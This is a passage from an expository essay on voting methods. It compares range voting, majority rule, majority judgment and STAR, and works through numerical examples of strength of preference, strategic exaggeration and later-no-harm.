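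The case violates the requirement that every conversion factor have the same expected value. Pivato says this requirement loses no generality, because one can multiply a voter's *uᵢ* by any systematic difference in the factors. That is correct for the abstract theorem, but the ballots must then reflect the rescaled utilities, which normalised ballots cannot do. For normalised ballots, the requirement is a substantive assumption that no political group cares more, on average, than another. Pivato states such a condition explicitly for methods based on rankings, requiring that voters with some preference orders not have systematically stronger preferences than voters with others.

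Differences in how people use the scale also fail to cancel when they are concentrated in one group. Suppose stakes are equal, but the 45 C supporters belong to a community that dislikes extreme marks and scores only between 4 and 6. They give C 6, B 5.8 and A 4. The totals are then A 730, B 701 and C 270, so A wins although B has the greatest sum of utilities. If cautious scorers were equally common in both groups, B would still win. Errors of judgment can also be shared within a group. If 20,000 people misjudge a candidate because they read the same misleading newspaper, their errors are not independent, which violates Pivato's assumption.

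Pivato leaves it to empirical research to determine which statistical assumptions real electorates satisfy. The reply is most plausible when strong and weak feelings are spread across the parties, as they might be when voters differ mainly over which candidate is more competent. It is least plausible when a policy imposes heavy losses on one group, because the size of the loss then also determines how people vote. The fishermen all oppose closure and care so much about it for the same reason. If the port had a hundred times as many residents and fishermen in the same proportions, the harbour would still close.

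## When strong minority preferences defeat a majority

In the harbour election, the 40 fishermen lost because normalised ballots did not reflect how much they had at stake. Defenders of majority rule object to range voting because, when score ballots do reflect strong preferences, a minority can defeat the candidate most voters like best.

### Two criteria that range voting fails

The majority criterion requires that a candidate win if more than half the voters rank them first. The Condorcet criterion requires that a candidate win if they would beat every other candidate head-to-head. Range voting fails both in the 55/45 election, where A is the first choice of 55 voters and the Condorcet winner, but B wins with the highest total score.

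A larger majority can lose too. In an example from LibreTexts' *What's Wrong with Approval Voting*, 80 of 100 voters rank A first and B second, and the other 20 rank A last. If everybody approves two candidates, B wins with 100 approvals to A's 80.

A scale with more steps gives a majority some protection if its members use it to score A above B. Suppose scores are whole numbers from 0 to *m*, and every voter in the majority scores A at least one point above B. Each voter in the minority can give B a lead of at most *m* points, so the minority must make up more than 1/(*m* + 1) of the electorate to elect B. That threshold is about 17% on a scale from 0 to 5, 9% on a scale from 0 to 10, and 1% on a scale from 0 to 99. The protection disappears if the majority's voters give A and B the same score, as the 80 did.

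Range voting can even elect a candidate whom a majority ranks last:

| Voters | X | Y | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| 25 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| 49 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| **Total** | 360 | 354 | **490** |

M would lose to either rival by 51 to 49. Smith thinks such a candidate sometimes ought to win, because the 51% may dislike M only slightly while the 49% like M a lot. But on normalised ballots, the 51% give M a 0 however mild their dislike is. M wins here because the 51% disagree about which rival they prefer.

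Smith also points out that range voting always elects a Condorcet winner of a kind, if each two-way contest goes to the candidate with more points. This is true of any method that adds up points, and it doesn't answer the objection, which is about how many people prefer A to B.

### The case for majority rule

Majoritarians start from political equality. Robert Dahl put equal votes first among five criteria for democracy, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) note in *Democracy and Proportionality*. Kenneth May showed in 1952 that when there are two options and voters report only which one they prefer, majority vote is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and always lets one voter's change of mind break a tie. In the 55/45 election, by contrast, each C supporter adds 9 points to B's lead over A and each A supporter subtracts only 2, so a C supporter has four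 and a half times as much influence on the choice between A and B.

Advocates of scoring use a different test of equality, which asks whether every possible ballot has an opposite that cancels it. Wolk and colleagues cite *Wesberry v. Sanders*, the 1964 case in which the US Supreme Court held that "the weight and worth of the citizens' votes" must be as equal as practicable. Range voting passes the test, since a ballot of 10, 8 and 0 and a ballot of 0, 2 and 10 together give every candidate 10 points. Plurality voting fails when three candidates stand, because cancelling a vote for A would take one vote for B and another for C.

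Range voting gives everyone the same opportunity to influence the result. The A supporters could have put 10 points between A and B but chose 2. A majoritarian can reply that they chose 2 because they were honest, and that a voting method shouldn't give less weight to people who admit their preference is mild. Nobody can check whether a C supporter's 9-point preference is real. The 55 could force A's victory by exaggerating in turn, but a majority shouldn't have to misreport its opinions to get its first choice.

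Majoritarians also worry about stability. Once B has won, 55 of the 100 voters would support a motion to replace B with A. Only a Condorcet winner is safe from every such motion. Smith predicts a "tremendous public outcry" if a voting method visibly failed to elect a Condorcet winner. He is reassured by the point about comparing totals, but a newspaper that had the ballots could easily count how many voters scored A above B.

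The strength of this argument depends on how people would try to overturn a result. The 55 voters who prefer A would win a recall vote, since it counts every vote equally. But protests and campaigns take effort, and the 45 who prefer B have more reason to make it, because they lose 9 points each when A governs, while the 55 lose only 2 each when B does. When majority preferences form a cycle, some majority would prefer to replace whoever wins, so no voting method can provide this kind of stability in every election.

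### The utilitarian answer

Smith replies with the example of an election in which 51% of voters think A is better by 1 unit of utility and 49% think B is better by 97. For every 100 voters, the majority gains 51 units if A is elected instead of B, and the minority loses 4,753. Majority vote elects A, and Smith concludes that the majority is wrong.

Whether a majority's choice also has the greater sum of utilities depends on the size of the majority and on how much each side cares. If a share *p* of the voters gain *g* each on average, and the rest lose *l* each, the majority's choice is better in total when

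*pg* > (1 − *p*)*l*, or *l*/*g* < *p*/(1 − *p*).

| Size of majority | Its choice has the greater sum unless the minority cares more than |
|---|---|
| 51% | 1.04 times as much |
| 55% | 1.22 times as much |
| 60% | 1.5 times as much |
| 80% | 4 times as much |
| 99.9% | 999 times as much |

The minority cares 4.5 times as much as the majority in the 55/45 election and 97 times as much in Smith's. Narrow majorities are therefore weak evidence about total utility, and overwhelming ones are fairly strong evidence.

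*Why I like STAR voting*, a post on the blog Technically Exists, gives a friendlier example. Three friends are choosing one topping for a pizza. All of them really like mushrooms, but two like pepperoni slightly better and the third is a vegetarian. Majority rule picks pepperoni, but the post reports that in several surveys most people picked mushrooms. Friends usually want to please one another, so the survey results may not carry over to politics. The post argues that political examples are biased too, because people have learned to equate "democracy" with "majority rule".

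Neither example is yet an argument for range voting. With only two options, pepperoni also wins with normalised ballots, by 20 to 10, as the blog acknowledges in a footnote.

In Smith's election, adding a third candidate can show that the majority's preference is mild. Suppose the 51 prefer A to B by 1 unit and B to C by *d* units, while the 49 place C somewhere between B and A. On a scale from 0 to 10, the 51 give A 10, B 10*d*/(*d* + 1) and C 0. The 49 give B 10 and A 0. A therefore has 510 points and B has 490 + 510*d*/(*d* + 1), so B wins if *d* exceeds about 0.04, which is true for almost any C whom the 51 like less than B. But if the 51 place C between A and B, they give B 0, and B's 490 points cannot beat A's 510.

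Majority rule can also leave everybody worse off over a series of decisions. Brighouse and Fleurbaey call this the paradox of the referenda. For example, three villages of equal size might vote together on three roads, one for each village. Each road is worth 3 units to every resident of the village it serves and costs everyone else 1 unit in tax, so each proposal loses by two villages to one. Yet if the villages built all three, everybody would gain 3 units from one road and lose 2 on the others, for a net gain of 1.

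Putting whole packages of roads to a majority vote doesn't solve the problem:

| Package | Village 1 | Village 2 | Village 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three roads | 1 | 1 | 1 | **3** |
| Roads 1 and 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Road 1 only | 3 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| No roads | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Villages 1 and 2 would drop the third road. Villages 1 and 3 would then drop the second, and villages 2 and 3 would drop the first. With no roads left, everyone would vote to build all three, and the cycle would start again. If the ballot lists every possible package, range voting with honest voters chooses all three roads. Each voter's utilities run from −2 to 3, so normalising them hides no differences in stakes. Voters in the majority on one decision may be in the minority on the next, so a rule that sometimes overrides majorities can benefit everyone.

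This answer is weak for a group that is always on the same side. Brighouse and Fleurbaey therefore also argue from equal respect. Some democratic theorists, such as Thomas Christiano, hold that equal consideration of people's interests requires equal power over common decisions. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that equal power subjects people with a lot at stake to the will of people with little at stake, and that power should instead be proportional to stakes. *Democracy beyond majoritarianism*, an essay on the website LessWrong, instead uses the principle of "one man, one vote" to defend relative utilitarianism.

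### One voter against 999

In Saari's example, the argument about strength of preference counts against approval voting. Of 1,000 voters, 999 slightly prefer A to B and one puts A last. If everyone approves their top two of the three candidates, B wins by a single approval. If a first choice is worth 1, a second 0.9 and a third 0, A totals 999 and B totals 900, so majoritarians and utilitarians agree that A should have won.

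B wins because an approval ballot records a candidate worth 0.9 and a candidate worth 1 identically, so the other 999 voters produce a tie and the lone voter breaks it. The strength of the lone voter's feelings doesn't affect the result. The Center for Range Voting admits a related weakness in *Prof. Donald G. Saari and his (sometimes wrong or wrongheaded) statements about voting*, a page that otherwise attacks Saari. In a race between a leftist, a centrist and a rightist, many voters on each side will approve the centrist as well as their own candidate, but hardly anyone will approve both extremes, which gives the centrist an advantage that has little to do with merit.

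Intermediate scores reduce the problem, because A needs only a few honest ballots to win. Smith guesses that about 10% of voters would be honest, which would be about 100 ballots, far more than A needs.

If B is worth *b* to each of the 999, every honest ballot takes 1 − *b* off B's total, so A needs more than 1/(1 − *b*) of them. At *b* = 0.99, this is more than 100. At *b* = 0.9995, it is more than 2,000, so B wins even if all 999 are honest. A utilitarian should welcome that result, since the 999 lose about half a unit in total when B wins and the lone voter gains nearly one unit. A majoritarian, who thinks the number of people should decide, will still object that one person has outvoted 999, even though scores can distinguish a mild majority preference from a negligible one.

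### When majority rule maximises utility

The two ideals agree if everyone has the same amount at stake. Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor studied this case in 1969 by asking how often a voting rule gives each person the result they want. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (Nakada, Nitzan and Ui, 2017) calls the probability of getting that result "responsiveness".

Suppose a group votes on a series of proposals. In each vote, count +1 for everyone who gets their way and −1 for everyone who doesn't. Siding with the majority makes the total as large as possible in every vote, so it also gives the highest average responsiveness, whatever the pattern of preferences. If everyone gains the same amount of utility from winning and loses that same amount from losing, the total also measures utility, and majority rule is utilitarian.

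A two-thirds rule does worse than majority rule. Suppose each member of a large group independently has a 60% chance of favouring any proposal. Proposals almost never reach two-thirds, so each person gets their way only about 40% of the time, compared with 60% under majority rule. Nakada and colleagues prove a related result for people who know nothing about future preferences. With an odd number of voters, simple majority is the only rule that treats voters alike and guarantees that, for every possible pattern of preferences, at least one person will get their way more than half the time.

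Marc Fleurbaey generalised the theorem to unequal stakes in 2008. Instead of +1 and −1, count each person's gain or loss. The total is now largest if each vote has a weight proportional to what the voter has at stake, and the side with the greater weight wins. Brighouse and Fleurbaey extend this to several options by giving each voter a separate weight for each pair. In the 55/45 election, the contest between A and B has weights of 2 and 9, and B wins by 405 to 110. B also beats C by 440 to 45, and A beats C by 550 to 450. These results follow the order of the totals, so they cannot form a cycle. (Brighouse and Fleurbaey also allow the weights to give priority to people who are worse off.)

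Honest range voting uses the same arithmetic, but voters choose their own weights. In Brighouse and Fleurbaey's scheme, the weights depend on people's interests, and it "does not suffice to feel strongly" to get a larger one. With the weights fixed, a voter choosing between two options can't gain by exaggerating. This answers the objection that range voting rewards exaggeration, but it requires a public authority to measure people's stakes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey also think citizens' stakes in major elections are comparable enough to justify equal votes, so their argument supports unequal weights for local decisions, such as closing a harbour, more than it supports range voting for a parliament.

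Voluntary voting may give strong preferences some extra weight without any authority having to assign it. The legal scholar John Hart Ely suggested in 1977 that people with less at stake are less likely to vote or to persuade others. If all of a 40% minority vote, they win once turnout among the other 60% falls below two-thirds. But turnout also depends on age, education and distance to the polling station, so it is a crude measure of how much someone cares.

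Majority rule and utilitarianism can agree even when voters' stakes differ. *Condorcet Meets Bentham* (Pivato 2014) gives a condition under which a Condorcet winner exists and is also the utilitarian winner. The condition concerns the difference in utility between two candidates for each voter. The sign of the median difference shows which candidate the majority prefers, and the sign of the mean shows which has the greater total utility. If the two signs match for every pair of candidates, majority preferences follow the order of total utility and cannot form a cycle. The candidate with the greatest total then beats every other candidate, so every Condorcet method elects the utilitarian winner without asking voters for scores.

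Pivato shows that certain plausible random processes produce such utilities with very high probability in a large population. The 55/45 election doesn't meet the condition, because B's advantage over A is −2 for the median voter but 2.95 on average. The median and mean can have opposite signs when many people gain a little and fewer people lose a lot.

Charles Manski takes a more cautious view of what a majority vote reveals. Manski (2024), in *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo*, assumes that everyone votes honestly and that utilities run from 0 to 1. Suppose everybody has a utility of 0.7 under the status quo, and 60% vote for a new policy. Each supporter expects something between 0.7 and 1 from it, and each opponent something between 0 and 0.7. The policy's average utility must therefore lie between

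0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 and 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88.

The status quo lies inside this range, so we cannot tell from the vote which option is better. Manski proves that this is always so when the vote and the welfare of the status quo are the only evidence. Adopting the policy could lower welfare by up to 0.28, whereas rejecting it could forgo a gain of at most 0.18. A planner who wants to minimize the largest possible mistake should therefore reject it, even though 60% want it. In general, such a planner adopts a policy if its share of the vote is greater than the average utility people already have. If that average were 0.3, a 40% vote would be enough.

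The reasoning is sensible, since people who are already doing well have little to gain and a lot to lose. Manski knows of no existing voting procedure whose threshold rises in this way. Using one would require officials to measure average welfare on a scale comparable between people, and voters would have reason to dispute the figures.

### Medians instead of totals

Other reformers want graded ballots but don't want strong feelings to decide the result. Balinski and Laraki, who invented majority judgment, give three main reasons for comparing median grades.

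Advocates of median-based voting want voters to use words such as "excellent", "good" and "reject", which have an order but no natural numerical values. Finding a median requires only that order, but adding up the grades requires giving them numbers, and the choice of numbers can change the winner. Suppose one candidate has an "excellent" and a "reject", and another has two "goods". If the three grades are worth 5, 3 and 0, the second candidate wins by 6 to 5. If an "excellent" is worth 7 instead, the first wins by 7 to 6.

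A median grade also has majority support. If a candidate's median grade is "good", a majority of voters think the candidate deserves at least "good", and a majority think at most "good", so a proposal to raise or lower the grade would not win a majority. Balinski and Laraki see this as a better form of majority rule than comparing candidates in pairs.

Finally, exaggeration affects the median less than the mean. Suppose five voters grade a candidate 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9. The median is 6 and the mean is 6.2. If the voter who gave 8 raises it to 10, the mean rises to 6.6 but the median stays at 6. A voter can't raise the median by raising a grade that is already above it, or lower the median by lowering a grade that is already below it.

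The same property makes medians insensitive to genuine losses. Here is Smith's 51/49 case as a pair of grades:

| Voters | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 6 | 5 |
| 49 | 0 | 10 |
| **Median** | **6** | 5 |
| **Total** | 306 | **745** |

Majority judgment elects A, whose total is 439 points short of a possible 745. B's median would be the same if the 49 voters had given B any grades from 5 upwards. In the 55/45 election, the majority judgment winner's total is 295 points, or 35%, short of a possible 845.

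Taking the median largely ignores extreme grades. This is sensible when the grades are all estimates of the same thing, such as the quality of a wine, because the extremes are probably mistakes. But when the grades describe how an election would affect different people, the extremes may come from those with the most to lose. A utilitarian therefore has reason to prefer medians to totals only if dishonest grades distort the totals by more than the medians lose by ignoring sincere extreme grades.

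Majority judgment, which elects the candidate with the highest median grade, doesn't guarantee that a majority's first choice wins either. Suppose three voters give A grades of 10, 5 and 0, and give B grades of 6, 4 and 10, respectively. Two of the three prefer A, but B wins because B's median is 6 and A's is 5. A Condorcet supporter can object to using medians for the same reason as to using totals.

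### Why STAR adds a runoff

Wolk and colleagues defend STAR's runoff because they want the winner to have broad support and to be the finalist more voters prefer. They also defend it on legal grounds, because many American election laws require the candidate with the most votes to win. Maine's highest court found that instant-runoff voting did not meet such a requirement.

The runoff also gives voters a reason to use intermediate scores. A voter who gives 5 stars to both a favourite and a good compromise candidate has no say between them if both become finalists. Scoring the compromise 4 still helps it reach the runoff, where the favourite would get the voter's full vote. STAR thus encourages voters to show how strong their preferences are, which range voting needs, but the runoff counts only which finalist each voter scored higher.

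STAR's runoff ignores how strongly voters prefer one finalist to the other, which can greatly reduce total satisfaction. In the 55/45 election, the runoff replaces B with A and loses the same 295 points as majority judgment. It would also choose pepperoni for the three friends. Technically Exists calls this drawback "surprisingly small", partly because normalised range ballots would choose pepperoni too and partly because STAR does well in simulations of total satisfaction. The first reason holds for a choice between two toppings but not for the 55/45 election, where normalised range ballots elect B.

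Nor does the runoff guarantee that a majority's first choice will win. It protects that candidate only if the candidate reaches the final:

| Voters | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 49 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| **Total** | 255 | **449** | 349 | 49 |

A is the first choice of 51 voters and would beat any rival head to head, but B and C reach the runoff, which B wins unanimously. If C had not run, A would have reached the runoff and beaten B by 51 to 49, even though B's total score is 194 points higher. In this example, whether STAR elects the majority's favorite or the candidate with the highest total depends on whether a second compromise candidate runs.

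People who want a firm guarantee for the majority can reverse the two steps. Smith//Score, a Condorcet method that Technically Exists also discusses, compares the candidates in pairs first and uses the score totals only when no candidate beats all the others. It elects A in both this election and the 55/45 election.

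## What happens when voters exaggerate

Critics of range voting regard exaggeration as its main weakness. In the 55/45 election, for example, A's supporters can elect A by cutting their score for B from 8 to 0.

### Gibbard's theorem

No reasonable voting method removes this temptation entirely, as Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975. Textbooks usually state their theorem for rankings, but Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen note in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting* (2018) that it also holds for scores. If a method leaves nothing to chance, can elect any of three or more candidates, and never lets a voter get a better result by misreporting their utilities, it is a dictatorship, in which one particular voter's favourite always wins.

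Range voting is not a dictatorship, so it must sometimes reward voters for false ballots. Suppose honest ballots put B ahead of A by 557 to 550. Any A supporter who scored B at 8 could have elected A alone by scoring B at 0 instead, which would have left B with 549. With only two candidates the problem disappears, because a voter who gives one of them 10 and the other 0 cannot exaggerate any further.

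Smith argues that range voting preserves a weaker kind of honesty because, with three candidates, a voter's best ballot never scores a worse candidate above a better one, though it may score them equally. That is true, but an A supporter who scores A, B and C at 10, 0 and 0 still hides an 8-point preference for B over C, and the utilitarian argument depends on the size of that preference.

### The best ballot in a large election

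A single ballot matters only when the leading candidates are almost level. Write *pₐᵦ* for the probability that candidates *a* and *b* are nearly tied for first place. If a voter scores them *xₐ* and *xᵦ*, the chance that her ballot takes the victory from *b* and gives it to *a* is proportional to (*xₐ* − *xᵦ*)*pₐᵦ*, because a 10-point gap can overturn twice as many narrow leads as a 5-point gap. The change is worth *Uₐ* − *Uᵦ* to her. The ballot's expected value is therefore proportional to the sum, over all pairs of candidates, of

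*pₐᵦ* × (*Uₐ* − *Uᵦ*) × (*xₐ* − *xᵦ*).

Collecting the terms that contain *xₐ* gives

*xₐ* × [the sum over all rivals *b* of *pₐᵦ*(*Uₐ* − *Uᵦ*)].

The bracketed term contains no scores, so the ballot's value changes linearly with *xₐ*. Candidate *a* should get the top score if the term is positive and the bottom score if it is negative. An intermediate score is equally good only when the term is zero.

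For an A supporter in the 55/45 election, the bracket for B is 8*p*(BC) − 2*p*(AB), so she should give B a 10 unless a tie between A and B is more than four times as likely as a tie between B and C. A C supporter should give B a 10 unless a tie between B and C is more than nine times as likely as one between A and B. If all ties are equally likely, the probabilities cancel out and the bracket is positive for every candidate who is better than the voter's average, which is the rule for approval ballots described earlier.

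In Smith's main model, opinion polls make some ties enormously more likely than others. If a million people vote independently and each has a 51% chance of choosing one of two candidates, the chance that a single vote decides the election is about 10⁻⁹⁰, and ties involving candidates further behind are far less likely still. This is why Smith's rational voters consider one tie at a time, starting with the most likely. The model assumes that everyone knows the 51% figure exactly. If every value from 0 to 100% were equally likely, Smith calculates that a single vote among a million would have roughly a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the election. The uncertainty in real polls lies between these extremes, so voters may have to weigh one tie against another.

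Smith derives a moving-average rule for the case where polls leave every candidate's total equally uncertain. The voter lists the candidates from most to least likely to win. She gives the top score to whichever of the first two she prefers and the bottom score to the other. She then gives each later candidate the top score if she rates them above the average of everyone before them on the list, and the bottom score otherwise. The rule uses the average because a candidate further down the list is equally likely to tie with any of those above.

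Suppose a voter's utilities for four candidates, in poll order, are 0, 9, 100 and 11:

| Candidate | Utility | Average of those before | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | – | 0 |
| X | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Y | 100 | 4.5 | 10 |
| Z | 11 | 36.3 | 0 |

The ballot puts X above Z, although the voter prefers Z. She supports X because the most likely tie is between X and W. She opposes Z because a victory for Z over Y would lower her utility by 89, while victories over W and X would raise it by only 11 and 2.

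Such ballots can produce a very bad result. In another of Smith's examples, 100 voters use the rule with six candidates, again in poll order. Each cell shows a utility and the resulting score.

| Voters | P | Q | R | S | T | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 → 0 | 11 → 10 | 1 → 0 | −10 → 0 | −1 → 0 | −10 → 0 |
| 25 | −10 → 10 | −11 → 0 | 1 → 10 | 10 → 10 | −1 → 10 | 10 → 10 |
| 25 | 2 → 10 | 1.99 → 0 | 1 → 0 | −15 → 0 | −1 → 10 | −15 → 0 |
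| 25 | 1.99 → 0 | 2 → 10 | 1 → 0 | −15 → 0 | −1 → 10 | −15 → 0 |
| **Total score** | 500 | 500 | 250 | 250 | **750** | 250 |

T wins, although all 100 voters prefer R to T and R has the greatest total utility. The example depends on polls that put the eventual winner fifth. A new poll would show T in the lead, and the voters would then change their ballots.

In Smith's simulations with randomly generated utilities, the strategic voting rule misordered candidates on about one ballot in 36 with four candidates and one in 15 with five. Smith therefore calls strategic range voters "astoundingly honest". But these figures count only errors of order, and a ballot with only 10s and 0s can avoid those errors and still show very little about strength of preference.

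### The collapse into approval voting

If every voter uses only the top and bottom scores, range voting becomes approval voting. In *Preference intensity representation*, Nuñez and Laslier (2014) prove that two voting methods that add up points are strategically equivalent in large elections if they have the same extremal ballots, apart from the size of the scale. A ballot is extremal if it doesn't amount to abstaining and isn't a mixture of other permitted ballots. For example, the ballot (10, 5, 0) is not extremal because it lies halfway between (10, 10, 0) and (10, 0, 0). In a large election its expected value is the average of theirs, so at least one of them is as good or better. Range voting and approval voting have the same extremal ballots, apart from scale, however many scores the range ballot offers, so they are strategically equivalent in large elections.

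The equivalence fails in small electorates. Suppose four members of a committee have voted, and the fifth has utilities of 10, 8 and 0 for A, B and C. She thinks the totals so far are either A 20, B 24, C 10 or A 5, B 24, C 28. She will give A a 10 and C a 0. If she gives B a 5, A wins the first case by 30 to 29 and B wins the second by 29 to 28, which is the best she can achieve in each. Giving B a 0 would let C win the second case, and giving B a 10 would let B beat A in the first. In a city election, she could never know the totals precisely enough to aim for such a narrow gap. Even for small electorates, Nuñez and Laslier's earlier working paper *Overstating* finds that adding more grades doesn't significantly change which candidates can win.

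The argument for range voting over approval voting therefore depends mostly on voters who don't maximise their own advantage. Smith expects an honest minority, and he also mentions voters who face a long list of unfamiliar names. On a range ballot they can give each unknown candidate a cautious average score, whereas on an approval ballot they must approve or reject, and most would probably reject. This too helps only honest voters, because a strategic voter would estimate the unknown candidate's utility and then give the top or bottom score as before.

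### Honest voters against strategic ones

With honest ballots, the 55/45 election gives A 550 points and B 845. Each A supporter who cuts B from 8 to 0 takes 8 points off B's total, so it takes 37 of them to make A win, by 550 to 549. The C supporters can resist by raising B from 9 to 10, which adds 45 points to B's total.

| A supporters who cut B to 0 | B's total if the 45 are honest | B's total if the 45 give B a 10 |
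|---|---|---|
| 0 | 845 | 890 |
| 36 | 557 | 602 |
| 37 | **549** | 594 |
| 42 | **509** | 554 |
| 43 | **501** | **546** |
| 55 | **405** | **450** |

A has 550 points in every case and wins where B's total is in bold. For A to win, at least 37 of its 55 supporters must exaggerate if their opponents vote honestly, and at least 43 if their opponents vote strategically.

Critics say that range voting transfers power from honest voters to strategic ones, and the table partly supports them. If between 37 and 42 of the A supporters exaggerate, the C supporters lose only because they were honest, and each gets a utility of 0 instead of 9. Total utility falls from 845 to 550.

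But honest voters lose influence in proportion to how mild their preferences are. An honest A supporter gives up four fifths of her influence over the contest between A and B, but she loses only 2 if B wins. An honest C supporter, who has much more at stake, gives up a tenth. Under plurality voting, someone who honestly names a hopeless favourite has no influence over the contest between the frontrunners, however much she cares about it.

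Exaggeration is also risky. Suppose 11 of the 55 A supporters stay at home and the other 44 all cut B's score to 0. The totals are then A 440, B 405 and C 450, so C wins, the candidate A supporters most dislike. If those 44 had scored B honestly, B would have won with 757. By exaggerating, they give up an outcome worth 8 to them for a chance at one worth 10, so they would need to trust the polls.

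The effect of strategic voting can depend heavily on whether both sides do it. *Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules* (2022) describes a model of two parties competing on a left–right line. In that model, social welfare is lowest when only one party's voters are strategic and highest when all voters are, because the threat from one side leads the other to choose a more moderate candidate. In the 55/45 election, a strategic reply from the C supporters also helps, unless 43 or more of the A supporters exaggerate. B then cannot win, whatever scores the C supporters give.

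### Allied factions and later-no-harm

Exaggeration is most dangerous when two groups need each other's support to beat a third. Suppose 30 voters like D best and E nearly as well, 25 like E best and D nearly as well, and both groups reject F. The remaining 45 want only F. Honest scores give D 500 points, E 490 and F 450.

Each allied group can keep its 8 for the other's candidate or cut it to 0:

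| | E supporters give D an 8 | E supporters give D a 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **D supporters give E an 8** | D 500, E 490, F 450: D wins | D 300, E 490, F 450: E wins |
| **D supporters give E a 0** | D 500, E 250, F 450: D wins | D 300, E 250, F 450: F wins |

The E supporters can elect their favourite by lowering their scores for D, provided the D supporters don't lower theirs for E. The D supporters can prevent this by threatening to do the same, but if both groups lower their scores, the candidate all 55 voters reject wins. Each group does best if it can convince the other that it will not give way.

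Voters can compromise by giving an ally an intermediate score. If each group gives its ally a 7, the totals are D 475, E 460 and F 450, so F loses whichever ally comes first. Under approval voting, a group can get the same effect only if about seven in ten of its members approve the ally and the rest don't, which is hard to organise.

In a 2001 letter to *Science*, Rob Richie, Terrill Bouricius and Philip Macklin gave a similar example against approval voting. Of 100 voters, 98 have voted, and the last two love Z and hate X. If the totals are Z 55, Y 60 and X 61, the two should approve both Y and Z to stop X. If the totals are Z 60, Y 61 and X 55, they should approve only Z to elect Z. Without knowing the totals, they can't tell which to do. Smith points out that range voting lets them give Y an intermediate score. But if each gives Y half a point, Y ties for first place in both cases, which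 only averages the results of the two approval ballots. Smith also replies that in his simulations, voters who know nothing about the totals and approve every candidate they rate above their own average lose less utility than honest instant-runoff voters, except in some elections with only five voters.

Supporters of instant-runoff voting, such as the American campaign group FairVote, see these examples as a reason to require later-no-harm. A method satisfies this criterion if a voter can never hurt a candidate by also supporting someone she likes less. Instant-runoff voting satisfies it because a ballot's second choice counts only after its first choice has left the race. In the election with D, E and F, E's supporters can safely rank D second. E drops out with 25 votes, those votes pass to D, and D beats F by 55 to 45.

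Seven American states adopted Bucklin voting from 1912 onwards, and their experience suggests that the concern is real. If nobody had a majority of first choices, officials added everyone's second choices, so marking a second choice could help defeat the voter's favourite. According to Smith, most voters responded by marking only one candidate, and every state eventually dropped the method.

Range voting fails later-no-harm, which is unavoidable for a utilitarian. In the 55/45 election, B has the higher total utility because the A supporters value B at 8. If they valued B at 0, A would have the higher total, by 550 to 405. To elect the candidate with the higher total in both cases, a method must let the A supporters' good opinion of B count against A. Instant-runoff voting avoids this by eliminating B in the first round because no voter ranks B first, even though every voter thinks well of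 B.

Nor does later-no-harm make honesty safe. The letter to *Science* claimed that an instant-runoff voter does best to rank the candidates sincerely, and Smith answers with this example:

| Ranking | Voters |
|---|---|
| C, A, B | 150 |
| A, B, C | 99 |
| B, C, A | 50 |
| B, A, C | 49 |

One more voter prefers A to B and B to C. If she ranks them honestly, A has 100 first-place votes, B has 99 and C has 150. B drops out, and C, her last choice, beats A by 200 to 149. If she instead ranks B first, A drops out and B, her second choice, beats C by 199 to 150.

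Under range voting, a voter never has to score another candidate above her favourite. Raising her favourite's score can change the result only by making the favourite win, so a top score for the favourite is always safe. However, giving points to a second choice can make her favourite lose. Under instant-runoff voting, naming a second choice is safe, but ranking her favourite first sometimes leads to a worse result for the voter.

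### How often a group can change the winner

In *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, Green-Armytage (2011) estimated how often eight voting methods reward strategy. He started with honest ballots and checked whether a group of voters who all preferred another candidate to the winner could elect that candidate by changing their ballots while everyone else stayed honest.

One set of elections used the American National Election Studies, which ask people to rate politicians from 0 to 100. Green-Armytage treated the respondents in each presidential election year from 1968 to 2008 as voters and held an election for every combination of the politicians they had rated. The table shows the results with three candidates. The last two columns show how often a simple tactic is enough: giving the preferred candidate the best possible rank or score, or giving the worst to the candidate who would win if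 everyone voted honestly. Minimax is a Condorcet method.

| Method | Any strategy works | Raising the preferred candidate works | Lowering the honest winner works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range voting | 59% | 22% | 45% |
| Approval voting | 58% | 22% | 50% |
| Borda count | 55% | 20% | 30% |
| Plurality | 29% | 29% | 0% |
| Minimax | 28% | 1% | 21% |
| Instant-runoff | 3% | 2% | 0% |

With six candidates, the figures rise to 93% for range voting and 22% for instant-runoff voting. Range voting was also among the most vulnerable methods, and instant-runoff voting among the least, in randomly generated electorates where voters prefer candidates with political positions similar to their own. Strategy under range voting is also easy to work out, because in practically every election where a group could succeed, its members only had to give their candidate the top score and the bottom score to the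 candidate who would win if everyone voted honestly. The equivalent strategy worked in only about two thirds of vulnerable instant-runoff elections.

These results are serious for anyone who assumes that voters will be honest, but they measure only the opportunity for strategic voting to change the result, without considering how good the winner under honest voting was. The 55/45 election counts as a failure for range voting because the A supporters can replace B with A, but as a success for instant-runoff voting because A wins in the first round and the C supporters can't change that. At worst, the A supporters' strategy makes range voting elect A, as instant-runoff voting does with honest ballots. The estimates also assume that the winning side doesn't respond and that the other voters can coordinate perfectly.

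Green-Armytage also considers what happens when every group can respond. Under range voting, any majority can elect whomever it likes by giving that candidate the top score and everyone else the bottom score. So if there is a Condorcet winner, some set of ballots elects that candidate and is stable, meaning that no group can gain by changing its ballots. No set that elects anyone else is stable, and if majority preferences form a cycle, no set is stable at all. With perfect information and coordination, range voting would therefore elect the same candidate as a Condorcet method (A in the 55/45 election), and strength of preference would no longer affect the result.

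### When strategy raises total utility

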